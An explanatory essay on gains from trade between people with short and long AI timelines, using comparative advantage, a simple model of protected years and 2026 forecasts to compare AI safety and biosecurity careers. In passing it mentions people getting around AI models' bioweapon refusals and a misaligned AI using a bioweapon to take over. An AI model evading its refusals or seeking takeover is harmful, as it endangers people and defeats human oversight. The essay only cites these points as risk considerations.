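# Gains from trade between people with short and long AI timelines

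## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Work to lower such risks falls broadly into two kinds. AI safety work tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Non-AI risk work deals with pandemics, nuclear war and society's general resilience to catastrophe. Which kind someone should choose for their career or donations depends a good deal on how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and informed people disagree about that by decades. Some of them think that people who expect it soon and people who expect it late could benefit from dividing the work between them or trading.

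Suppose Ines, a trained virologist, expects AI to transform the world around 2030, while Martin, who writes machine-learning software, expects this around 2060. Both want to lower existential risk, and neither minds who gets the credit. What should each of them work on? If they go by their beliefs, Ines moves into AI safety and Martin into pandemic prevention, and each lacks training in their new field. If they go by their training, each spends a career on the problem that the other worries about. If they average their opinions first, they may well end up in the same field.

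### Timelines and transformative AI

A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Holden Karnofsky used it in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", but Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. The working meaning is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

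Forecasters rarely use exactly that threshold, so their dates are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord collects several forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology.

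People with short and long timelines disagree less than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's runs from 3 years to 100. A short-timeline person expects transformative AI within a few years but should still give some probability to the 2050s, while a long-timeline person expects it decades from now but should give some to the next five years. This matters for trade because Ines and Martin will each see at least some value in the other's cause. The labels have also changed meaning, as Ord notes by citing the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" once meant ten to twenty years, which is roughly what many defenders of long timelines now say.

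### Marginal value and comparative advantage

Ines has to decide how much one more person would add to AI safety, given everyone already working on it, rather than how much the field matters as a whole. This is the marginal value of another person. It usually falls as more people join a field, because the first people take the best opportunities. Economists call this diminishing returns.

*Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a small example to show how much comparative advantage matters. Carlie and Dave can each do research or outreach, and the figures are in units of impact.

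| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If Carlie and Dave can both do outreach without getting in each other's way, they should, for a total of 11 units. Now suppose each role has room for only one person. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research produce 8, while the reverse produces 6. So Dave should do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie is and than he is at outreach. Moving him from outreach to research loses 3 units, while moving her would lose 5.

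For that reason 80,000 Hours calls research Dave's comparative advantage, meaning the job in which he does the most good once the two of them coordinate. Economists say the person with a comparative advantage in something is the one who gives up the least of the other output for each unit of it. By that definition research is Carlie's comparative advantage, because she gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4. The two definitions disagree here because each role takes exactly one whole person, so the best assignment depends on the total given up rather than the amount given up per unit.

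The classic example of comparative advantage comes from Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). England needs the yearly labour of 100 men to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. Portugal is better at making both, but it still gains by making wine and importing English cloth, because it gives up less than one unit of cloth to make a unit of wine, while England would give up 1.2.

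Two cautions apply when extending this example to Ines and Martin. First, the advice to Dave holds only if Carlie responds to what he does. If he had insisted on outreach regardless, 80,000 Hours points out, her best choice would have been research, where she would add 2 instead of nothing. Second, the example has room for only one person in each role. In a field of several hundred people, one newcomer hardly changes how much the next one adds, and 80,000 Hours is unsure how much comparative advantage matters at that scale. Diminishing returns may therefore be only a weak reason for any two members of a community to take different roles, even if they are a strong reason for the community as a whole to spread out.

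Ines and Martin also differ from Ricardo's two countries, which both want cloth and wine. They might agree exactly on how much AI safety research and pandemic work each of them could produce and still disagree about what any of it is worth, and this difference matters throughout the subject.

### Three arrangements

"Gains from trade" between people with short and long timelines can mean any of three arrangements. All three send different people, or different people's money, to different causes, so they are easy to confuse.

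In *sorting by belief*, each person works on the cause that their own timelines favour, without any agreement between them. For example, Ines works on AI safety and Martin works on pandemics. Any gain comes from the group covering both causes instead of crowding into one. This doesn't require people to trust each other, though strictly speaking it isn't a trade.

In a *work swap*, each person works on the cause that the other thinks more important. The gain comes from skill, because each person is better than the other at the work they take on. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money), gives the standard illustration. Allison has a doctorate in machine learning but cares most about animal suffering. Bettina is an economist and former farm-animal activist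 who now thinks AI is vastly more important. If they change places, more gets done on both causes, so the swap is an improvement however valuable either cause really is. The post calls this "talent trading". It adds that literally changing places is probably not viable in most cases, and that a more workable version has a donor compensate the cause that loses the worker.

In a *donation exchange*, one side funds the other's cause now, and the other side repays it later if the world is still intact. The forum post *Trade between altruists with different AI timelines* gives the example of Alice, who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), and with it an existential catastrophe, within about five years, and Bob, who thinks AGI is far off and prefers to give to global health. Bob gives to AI safety until 2030. If no existential catastrophe has happened by then, Alice gives to global health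 until she has donated more than Bob did, with interest. Both sides gain because each cause gets money when its supporter thinks money matters.

A donation exchange doesn't require either person to be good at anything, and a work swap would make sense even if it all took place in one afternoon. A successful work swap produces more useful work on both causes, whoever turns out to be right about AI, but a donation exchange may not benefit both causes. If Alice is right, the catastrophe will come before Bob's cause receives its money. Both expect to gain when they agree to the exchange, but each person's expectation depends on a belief that the other rejects.

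### Pareto improvements and moral trade

A Pareto improvement is a change from some default that at least one party prefers and no party opposes, each judging by their own values and beliefs. In *Moral Trade*, Toby Ord (2015) draws this as a graph. Each party scores every available option, including the default, which is what would happen without a deal. The only candidates for agreement are options that at least one party scores higher than the default and neither scores lower.

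We can draw such a graph for Ines and Martin using made-up figures. Suppose each produces 3 units of work a year in the field they trained in and 1 unit in the other. Ines values one unit of AI safety work as much as ten units of pandemic work, and Martin values one unit of pandemic work as much as ten units of AI safety work.

| Option | AI safety work | Pandemic work | Ines's score | Martin's score |
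|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own belief (default) | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| They swap | 3 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| Both do AI safety | 4 | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Both do pandemic work | 0 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The swap is a Pareto improvement on the default. Ines would prefer that both of them do AI safety, which is her best option in the table, but Martin would refuse because he would get 4 points when he could have had 11. The table also shows why they need an agreement. Without one, Ines would choose AI safety, because she counts 10 points from doing it badly and only 3 from doing virology well. If she thought AI safety were only twice as valuable as virology, unit for unit, she would stay in virology without an agreement.

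In one of Ord's examples of moral trade, Victoria, who worries about animals, starts giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty, and in return Paul, who worries about poverty, gives up meat. Both think the trade makes the world better. The EA Forum's topic page *Moral trade* uses the term for almost any such deal between people with different moral views. Ord defines it more narrowly, as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He excludes a swap in which one charity gives another a car in return for a website redesign. Both charities think the swap improves the world, but it was made possible by their different needs rather than different morals. He also warns that a moral trade is guaranteed to improve the world only according to the views of the people who make it, and that the main practical obstacle is trust, including trust that the other person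 would not have done the same thing anyway.

Ines and Martin are not engaged in moral trade by the strict definition, because they want the same thing and disagree about a date. Ord remarks in a footnote that different beliefs give people reason for regular trade, and that much stock-market trading happens only because buyers and sellers have different expectations for the same share. A few writers have wanted a separate name for the altruistic version. Linch (2021), in *Epistemic Trade*, proposed that term for a case where two people share an objective, hold different theories of how to reach it, find different actions burdensome, and so each act on the other's theory. Ozzie Gooen, commenting under the post in 2024, suggested widening the term to cover any deal from which both sides gain by their own beliefs. His version includes many ordinary bets, so a deal can be an epistemic trade in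 that sense without doing the world any good.

Real cases mix differences in belief with differences in values. Bob's preference for global health over AI safety may come partly from his timelines and partly from how he weighs people alive today against people who might live later. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) thought that many of effective altruists' disagreements over causes come down to values, such as how much animals count, and that many others are about what anyone can know, such as how far we can reason about the distant future.

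Parties to a trade benefit from knowing whether they disagree about facts or values. Facts are the same for everybody, so Martin's opinion about AI is evidence that Ines ought to take into account, and hers is evidence for him. Learning that someone has different values doesn't give either of them the same reason to change their own. A trade based on different values can therefore survive any amount of honest conversation, but one based on different timelines may shrink as the parties discuss it.

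### Two things "following the consensus" can mean

The obvious alternative is for the group to agree on an averaged estimate of timelines, or of the value of each cause, and act on that. If the group takes the midpoint between Ines's 2030 and Martin's 2060, it gets 2045, and a plan built around 2045 does nothing for a world in which AI arrives in 2030. If it mixes their two probability distributions instead, the result still gives weight to both dates. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that people could do a lot worse than to mix the forecasts of three well-known experts in this way.

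Acting on the average could also mean two different things. Everyone could join the top-ranked cause, or the group could split its effort, adding people to whichever cause would gain more from the next person until both would gain equally. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* leans towards splitting, since it recommends evaluating the members of a closely linked community as a single agent. Ord likewise wants funders and career advisers to consider the portfolio as a whole. From Kokotajlo's forecast, he calculates a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later, and he thinks it would clearly be a mistake to plan only for the most likely of these. Tomasik has a reservation about any averaging. He would rather see different groups try different things and argue about who is right, because he expects them to learn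 faster that way, though this is his judgement and he has no data for it.

Much of the case for dividing people by belief depends on which of the two alternatives it is compared with. Suppose half of a hundred people have Ines's timelines, half have Martin's, and the averaged view puts AI safety slightly ahead. If everyone joins the top cause, all hundred go into AI safety. Sorting by belief would send fifty to each cause, which looks much better if returns diminish at all steeply. But a group that splits its effort by the averaged view might send fifty-five people into AI safety and forty-five into the other cause. Sorting produces nearly the same division, so any real advantage it has over this split must come from which people end up in which cause.

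## How a belief about timelines changes the value of non-AI work

A defence against pandemics has less time to be useful if AI is about to transform the world. A small model can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters to Ines and Martin. Its inputs are illustrative, so it is better for finding out which assumptions most affect the result than for estimating the value of a real project.

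### Years of protection

Suppose a biosecurity project takes L years to start working and then protects people until transformative AI arrives. We count no protection after that, because AI will have either made pandemics easy to stop or caused a catastrophe of its own. If AI arrives T years from now, the project gives T − L years of protection, or none if T is less than L.

The simplest way to describe a person's timelines is an exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year for as long as AI has not yet arrived. If the mean is m years, the project has a chance of e^(−L/m) of starting before AI does. If it does start, the expected wait from that moment is again m years, because under this distribution the years already gone by make no difference. Multiplying the two gives:

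expected years of protection = m × e^(−L/m)

With a lag of three years, Ines, whose m is about 5, expects 5 × e^(−0.6), or roughly 2.7 years of protection. Martin, whose m is about 30, expects 30 × e^(−0.1), or roughly 27 years. Even if they agree on the yearly chance of a pandemic and on how much the project would lower it, Martin will think the project ten times as valuable as Ines does.

Ines thinks there is only a 14% chance that AI will take more than ten years, but that possibility accounts for almost 60% of the 2.7 years of protection she expects from biosecurity work. Most of the work's value to her therefore depends on AI taking longer than she expects.

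### The same calculation for AI safety

Longer timelines have the opposite effect on AI safety work, making it less valuable to do today. Research done now may not suit the systems of 2060, and people working just before AI arrives will know more about the systems they face. Suppose the relevance of today's work fades as e^(−t/10), where t is the number of years until AI arrives, so that work done ten years early keeps 37% of its relevance. Under the exponential distribution with mean m, the expected relevance is 10/(10 + m), which is 0.67 for Ines and 0.25 for Martin.

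For each unit of relevant AI safety work, biosecurity offers about 4 years of protection on Ines's timeline and about 109 on Martin's. Biosecurity's value relative to AI safety is therefore about 26 times higher for Martin than for Ines.

To choose between the causes, Ines and Martin also need to know how the value of biosecurity work compares with that of AI safety work. Let v be the value of one year of protection, as a fraction of the value of fully relevant AI safety work. Ines prefers biosecurity if v is above about 0.24, and Martin prefers it if v is above about 0.009. Their timelines lead them to different causes only when v is between those two figures. Both should choose biosecurity if v is above that range and AI safety if it is below.

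The gap also depends on how unsure they are. If Ines were certain that AI would come in five years and Martin were certain it would come in thirty, the same assumptions would give a gap of about 160-fold instead of 26-fold. Uncertainty narrows the gap because each gives some probability to the timeline the other expects. About three quarters of the value Martin sees in AI safety comes from the 28% chance he gives to AI arriving within ten years.

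### If AI raises biological risk first

This section has so far assumed that both of them face the same risk of a pandemic each year. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), an online essay, gives a reason to doubt that. AI companies can train their models to refuse to help with bioweapons, but people find ways around refusals, and at least one competitor will probably release a model without good refusals. The essay's main argument would hold even if every refusal worked. Faster science brings humanity closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that kills everyone, even if no AI helps to make it. The essay's guess is that humanity would probably have that knowledge within a hundred years anyway. If AI packs a century of progress into the next decade, that knowledge comes by 2036, and governments have far less time to prepare.

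In the model, the project's value depends on the yearly risk multiplied by the years of protection, so a yearly risk about ten times higher in the short-timeline world cancels the gap in the first calculation. Say the chance of a pandemic that ends humanity is 0.01% a year in Martin's world and 0.1% a year in Ines's. Both would expect a total risk of about 0.27% over the years when the project would be working. They would still disagree about AI safety, but the 26-fold gap would shrink to less than threefold.

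The tenfold increase in hazard that Ines needs is hard to defend for the period before transformative AI arrives. The essay's century of science in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up, but AI that could do this would already be transformative, so most of the extra danger would come after the period the model covers. Before then, AI might speed up biology by half or double its pace, and the hazard would presumably rise by a similar factor.

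Ines has a better reason to care about pandemics, which is that defences could still matter after transformative AI arrives, so the count of protected years should not stop there. If they matter for ten more years, Ines expects 12 years of protection and Martin 37. That is only a threefold gap, and a hazard three times higher in her world would close it. Whether those extra ten years are realistic depends on how fast AI goes from speeding up research to being able to shut down all dangerous biology. The essay's author thinks the biological risk would be lowest if that took very little time, but this would also leave very little time to make the AI safe. Someone who expects a slow transition should therefore value biosecurity more under short timelines than someone who expects everything to happen within months.

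One reader objected that, in the essay, AI speeds up biological research but not the systems for managing it. Another pointed to computer security, where a developer can hold back a powerful model for a while so that defenders can fix the weaknesses it finds. A third agreed that defence can win in computer security, but said nobody knows whether it can in biology, where defenders would have to protect nearly all life on Earth. Another suggestion was to steer AI towards monitoring and detecting outbreaks, which could give people much more time to respond.

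None of this measures how fast the hazard is rising. The laboratory evidence concerns what AI can help design. Robert Wiblin opens an interview with Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, by describing scientists who had an AI model design genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. When they built the viruses in a lab, many were viable, and some outperformed existing viruses of the same family. This result makes the worry more credible, but it is far from enough to estimate a yearly probability of catastrophe.

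### Nuclear war, resilience and projects with short lags

The same formula works for other non-AI causes if we change the lag. These are the expected years of protection for a few lags.

| Time before the project works | Ines (m = 5) | Martin (m = 30) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 | 29.5 | 6.5-fold |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 27 | 10-fold |
| 10 years | 0.7 | 21.5 | 32-fold |

An arms control treaty that takes a decade to negotiate belongs in the bottom row, and a better crisis hotline between two nuclear powers might belong in the top one. The choice between them matters a great deal to Ines, but Martin loses little by waiting. A shorter lag can't bring them to agreement, though. Martin values even a project that works from the first day six times as much as Ines does, because he expects six times as many years of benefit.

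A limited working life narrows the gap much more. If a stockpile of protective equipment is ready in six months and expires five years later, Ines expects about 2.9 years of use from it and Martin about 4.5. Their estimates are close because the equipment will expire before the later decades that Martin expects.

Martin has his own reason to consider how long interventions take to have an effect if he isn't very confident in his timelines. In a discussion under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), Jim Buhler asked Vasco Grilo, who is sceptical of short timelines, whether being less confident should move him towards interventions that also do well if AI comes soon. Buhler's example was giving to the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, rather than getting people to consume fewer unhealthy products, whose benefits come far later.

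Unlike pandemic prevention, resilience work, such as securing food supplies or preparing to rebuild after a disaster, can help after almost any catastrophe that leaves survivors, including one caused by AI. There is therefore less reason to stop counting its benefits when AI arrives. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasts from a project in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. If both figures refer to the same size of disaster, other causes account for at least 3.5 percentage points, or about 0.15% a year. Martin would then expect a risk of about 4% over his 27 years, and Ines about 0.4% over her 2.7. Nobody can yet check how well AI systems forecast events this rare, and Harford himself is wary of how much we can learn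 from such numbers.

### Cotra's case for biosecurity under short timelines

The model allows people with short timelines to choose biosecurity, and at least one well-known person with short timelines has recommended it. Ajeya Cotra (2025) wrote in *Ajeya's Quick takes* in October that a number of generalists should probably switch from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. She meant people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and generally getting things done. She was sure that AI was the bigger problem, putting existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and about 1 to 3% from biology. But she thought biosecurity was much more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work still to do, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She thought the switch would suit people with a background in engineering or the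 hard sciences who wanted clear feedback on technical problems but were a poor fit for machine-learning research.

By Cotra's percentages, AI is 7 to 30 times as large a risk. If the value of adding a person falls in proportion to the number already in the field, a newcomer does more good in biosecurity once AI safety has more than 7 to 30 times as many people. This assumes an equal amount of useful work to be done per person. Cotra gave no headcount, but she thought useful work was easier to find in biosecurity, which lowers the ratio needed. In the model's terms, she was claiming that v is high for this kind of person. Much of the work she listed could also start protecting people fairly soon, so short timelines would reduce its value less than they would for a slow project.

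Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines, asked what the 1 to 3% included and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra replied that she was largely deferring to ASB, a colleague on the biosecurity team who had timelines about as short as hers and had factored them into the numbers. She guessed that the figure covered people using AI to make worse pathogens, but not a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take over. She thought the comparison was somewhat unfair to biosecurity, though not hugely, because better defences would also help against such an AI.

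Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk miss much of what is at stake with AI, such as how good the future could be if AI goes well, and perhaps AI-enabled coups. He mentioned a general rule of working on whatever will dominate the future once someone develops it, especially if that may be soon. Cotra accepted this as a much stronger reason to stay in AI for anyone who is moved by it and suited to the work. But she said most generalists in AI were working on takeover and ordinary misuse, and for them the comparison with biosecurity was close to like for like. Her reply seems fair, but it only describes what these people work on now and doesn't show that they should be working on it.

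The philosopher David Thorstad doubted the figure for biological risk. He said there was not much evidence for existential risk from biology, and that when people did tell him what worried them, their concerns weren't very plausible. ASB answered with mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that life uses, which immune systems might fail to recognise. One example shows that there is some risk, but not that it is 1% rather than 0.01%. At 0.01%, there would be little case for switching.

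Others give similar advice. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more people work on it*, a forum post, reports that biosecurity has a clear plan and available funding but lacks entrepreneurial people to run big projects, who needn't have a background in biology. It recommends the field only to the next three to five such people who are undecided. Julian Hazell also endorsed Cotra's advice, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Cotra said biosecurity was not her field, and her numbers rely mostly on one colleague, so all this is informed opinion from a small circle.

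Cotra has become more alarmed about AI since then. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her, now at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If a person's mean timeline falls from five years to two, a project with a three-year lag drops from 2.7 expected years of protection to 0.4, while one with a six-month lag drops from 4.5 to 1.6. Anyone who follows her 2025 advice with 2026 timelines should therefore favor biosecurity projects with short lags.

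### How far apart forecasters are in 2026

The AI Futures Project is at the short end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The project's forecasts have shortened considerably since April. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030.

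The main cause was a METR report from 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees more deeply. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and concludes that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

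A February 2026 survey asked people at a summit on existential risk when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers was 2033. Respondents who gave dates up to 2032 leaned towards devoting more resources to preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned clearly towards devoting fewer. This hints that timelines shape priorities in practice as they do in the model, though the sample was small and the organisers chose whom to invite.

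The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it does agree, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that condition, the experts' median would be later, somewhere in the 2050s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were more conservative still. In an analysis of that survey that Grilo quotes, the median researcher thought it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations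 would be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. A quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Past errors give some reason to discount the later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most of these errors concerned benchmarks and revenue, though, and most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and GDP by now. So it is hard to say how much the same error affects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive.

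These groups may disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. A commenter under Grilo's post objects that a system that clearly isn't a general intelligence could meet all the conditions in a question about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. But definitions can't explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, yet the group expects AI to reach it decades earlier.

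The forecasts' different conditions explain some of the remaining gap between them. The institute's panel has to agree that AGI exists, which could take some time. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Someone choosing a career needs to allow for governments or companies slowing it down, since any slowdown adds years in which non-AI work can be useful. Ines also wants to know when pandemic defences will stop being useful. None of these forecasts covers that, and an automated researcher would not end pandemics as soon as it started work.

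If we ignore all this and put the two ends of the range into the model, the gap is much larger than the one between Ines and Martin. Someone whose median is a year away has a mean of about 1.5 years and expects roughly ten weeks of protection from a project with a three-year lag. Someone with the superforecasters' median of 2047 expects about 27 years of protection from the same project, over a hundred times as much. For the stockpile that is ready in six months and expires five years later, their estimates would differ only about fourfold.

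## Matching people to causes when skills and beliefs differ

Choosing AI safety because of short timelines is a sensible rule for people who are equally good at every kind of work, but it ignores differences in what people can produce. For Ines and Martin, those differences reverse the answer. Each is assumed, as earlier, to produce 3 units a year in the field they trained in and 1 in the other. If they swap, so that each works in the field they trained in, they produce three times as much of both kinds of work as they would if sorted by belief, so the swap is better no matter when AI arrives.

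The result depends on how skills line up with beliefs. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for AI safety work and the second is for pandemic work.

| | Ines can do | Martin can do | Sorting by belief | Work swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills match beliefs | 3 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Equal skills | 2 or 2 | 2 or 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Skills cross beliefs | 1 or 3 | 3 or 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

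### The condition for a swap

Write s for the short-timeline person's output and l for the long-timeline person's. Sorting by belief gives s_AI units of AI safety work and l_bio units of pandemic work, while a swap gives l_AI and s_bio. Now take anyone who puts a weight of w on a unit of AI safety work and 1 − w on a unit of pandemic work. That person should favour the swap if

w(l_AI − s_AI) + (1 − w)(s_bio − l_bio) > 0

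The swap is better for every value of w if both brackets are positive, and worse for every value if both are negative. The weights matter only when the brackets have opposite signs, which happens when one person is better at both kinds of work. So the first things to find out are who is better at AI safety and who is better at pandemic work. This doesn't require deciding how much one is worth compared with the other, which Ines and Martin can't agree on.

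The condition compares a swap with sorting by belief, so it is useful only if Ines and Martin would both switch fields to follow their beliefs. Without an agreement, Ines will leave virology only if she values a unit of AI safety work more than three times as much as a unit of pandemic work. Martin will leave machine learning only if he values a unit of pandemic work more than three times as much as a unit of AI safety work. For both to leave, their relative valuations must differ by a factor of more than nine, the product of their two skill ratios. In the simple model of protected years, they differed by a factor of 26, so both could leave. If pandemic defences stay useful for ten years after AI arrives, the factor falls to about eight, and at least one of them will stay in their current field even without an agreement.

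A swap may then be impossible. Suppose Ines values AI safety work at twelve times pandemic work and Martin, given the 26-fold gap between them, values it at a little under half. He stays in machine learning and she joins him in AI safety. Ines values their 4 units of AI safety work at 48 and the 3 units of each kind of work from a swap at 39, so she won't go back to virology. A work swap requires people whose disagreement is large compared with how specialised they are.

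A commenter under *Comparative advantage in the talent market* doubted that such trades make sense between people with the same values. The commenter argued that each person should do whatever has the most impact at the margin, and that if both can gain from trading, either their values differ or one of them is mistaken. Ines and Martin share their values, and at least one of them is probably wrong about AI. But neither knows which, and w can reflect a difference of opinion as easily as a difference in values. The objection is a better reason for them to keep discussing timelines than to refuse a swap if they still disagree afterwards.

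### When one person is better at both

Suppose instead that Ines can produce 4 units of AI safety work or 8 of pandemic work, while Martin can produce 2 of either. If each works on the cause they believe in, they produce 4 units of AI safety work and 2 of pandemic work. A full swap gives 2 and 8, which is better only for people who put a weight below 0.75 on AI safety, where the two weights sum to 1. If Ines values a unit of AI safety work ten times as much as a unit of pandemic work, her weight on AI safety is 0.91 and she will refuse the swap.

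Ines and Martin can still do better than sorting. Ines gives up 2 units of pandemic work for each unit of AI safety work, while Martin gives up only 1, so Martin has the comparative advantage in AI safety although he is half as good at it. If he moves to AI safety and Ines divides her time equally, they produce 4 units of each, which is as much AI safety work as before and twice as much pandemic work.

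Ines gains little from that arrangement by her own valuation. If she spends 60% of her time on AI safety instead, they produce 4.4 and 3.2, which is more of both than sorting gives. Any share between half and three quarters also produces more of both. Within that range, Ines wants a higher share and Martin wants a lower one.

Few employers offer half a research job, and people who divide their time may get less done. A larger group can avoid this problem. With ten people like Ines and ten like Martin, sorting gives 40 and 20. If all ten Martins and five of the Ineses do AI safety while the other five Ineses do pandemic work, the totals are 40 and 40, and everyone has one full-time job.

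### Swapping timelines within AI safety

The same logic can apply to two people in one field. Kasey Shibayama's forum post *Timeline Swapping* describes a highly experienced machine-learning researcher who expects the crucial period for AI to come in 20 to 30 years, so she spends much of her time building the AI safety community. A newer, less skilled researcher thinks the crucial period has already begun, so he might take a job at an AI organisation where he does as much good as possible now but learns little. Shibayama suggests that both would be better off if each acted on the other's timelines.

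This swap is easier than moving between virology and machine learning, because both people stay in AI safety. Whether both gain depends on how good the junior is at long-term work. He has more working years ahead, so his skills are worth developing if AI comes late. But the senior may well be better at building a community, since she has the contacts and the reputation.

As an invented example, suppose the senior can do 6 units of urgent research or 4 of community-building, and the junior can do 1 or 2. Sorting by belief puts the senior on community-building and the junior on research, which produces 1 unit of research and 4 of community-building. A full swap produces 6 and 2. Most people would prefer the swap, but a senior who gives urgent research less than about 0.29 of the total weight would not. If she instead splits her time equally and the junior does only community-building, they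 produce 3 and 4, which is three times as much research as sorting by belief and the same amount of community-building.

### Position and career stage

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks that even if everyone shared one forecast, people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate more on very short timelines, and high-school students more on longer ones. Someone inside an AI company can try to change its policies this month. A student can't, but may have a lot of influence in 2050.

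Suppose everyone gives a 30% chance to AI arriving within five years. An employee of an AI company could do 10 units of good by working on urgent problems if AI arrives by then, or 3 units by building up the field if it arrives later. The urgent work has an expected value of 3 and field-building 2.1. A student might do 0.5 units through urgent work or 3 through field-building, for expected values of 0.15 and 2.1. The employee should switch to field-building only if the chance of early AI is below 23%, and the student should switch to urgent work only if it is above 86%. Between those two figures, disagreement about timelines doesn't change what either should do.

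*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends much the same calculation, in which a researcher estimates each plan's marginal impact in three timeline scenarios, weights each estimate by the scenario's probability, and chooses the plan with the highest expected impact. It adds that a risk-averse person might combine plans to have some impact in every scenario, for example by choosing urgent research that is also good preparation for later research.

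If the two researchers in Shibayama's example accept this reasoning, they may not need to trade. The senior should do urgent work because she can do it well, and the junior should build up his skills. But the reasoning is harder to apply to the junior, because Delaney advises people in AI companies to work on short timelines, and the junior is still deciding whether to join one.

Delaney also asks which timelines deserve more attention overall. Several reasons favour short ones. If AI comes soon, fewer people will get the chance to work on AI safety, so each counts for more, and it is easier to predict what the AI will be like. It is also easier to move from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse, although some long-term work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end. Other reasons favour long timelines. Many people in the field are junior and will be more influential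 later, some international agreements have to go through many stages, and the Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI. Longer timelines might also be the ones in which the best futures are achievable, because people would have more time to prepare.

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the overall chance is low, most of the danger probably lies in AI arriving unusually early, before people are ready. If the chance is very high, a good outcome may be likely only if AI comes late, so that is where extra work could change the outcome. Two people with the same timelines could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one is more pessimistic.

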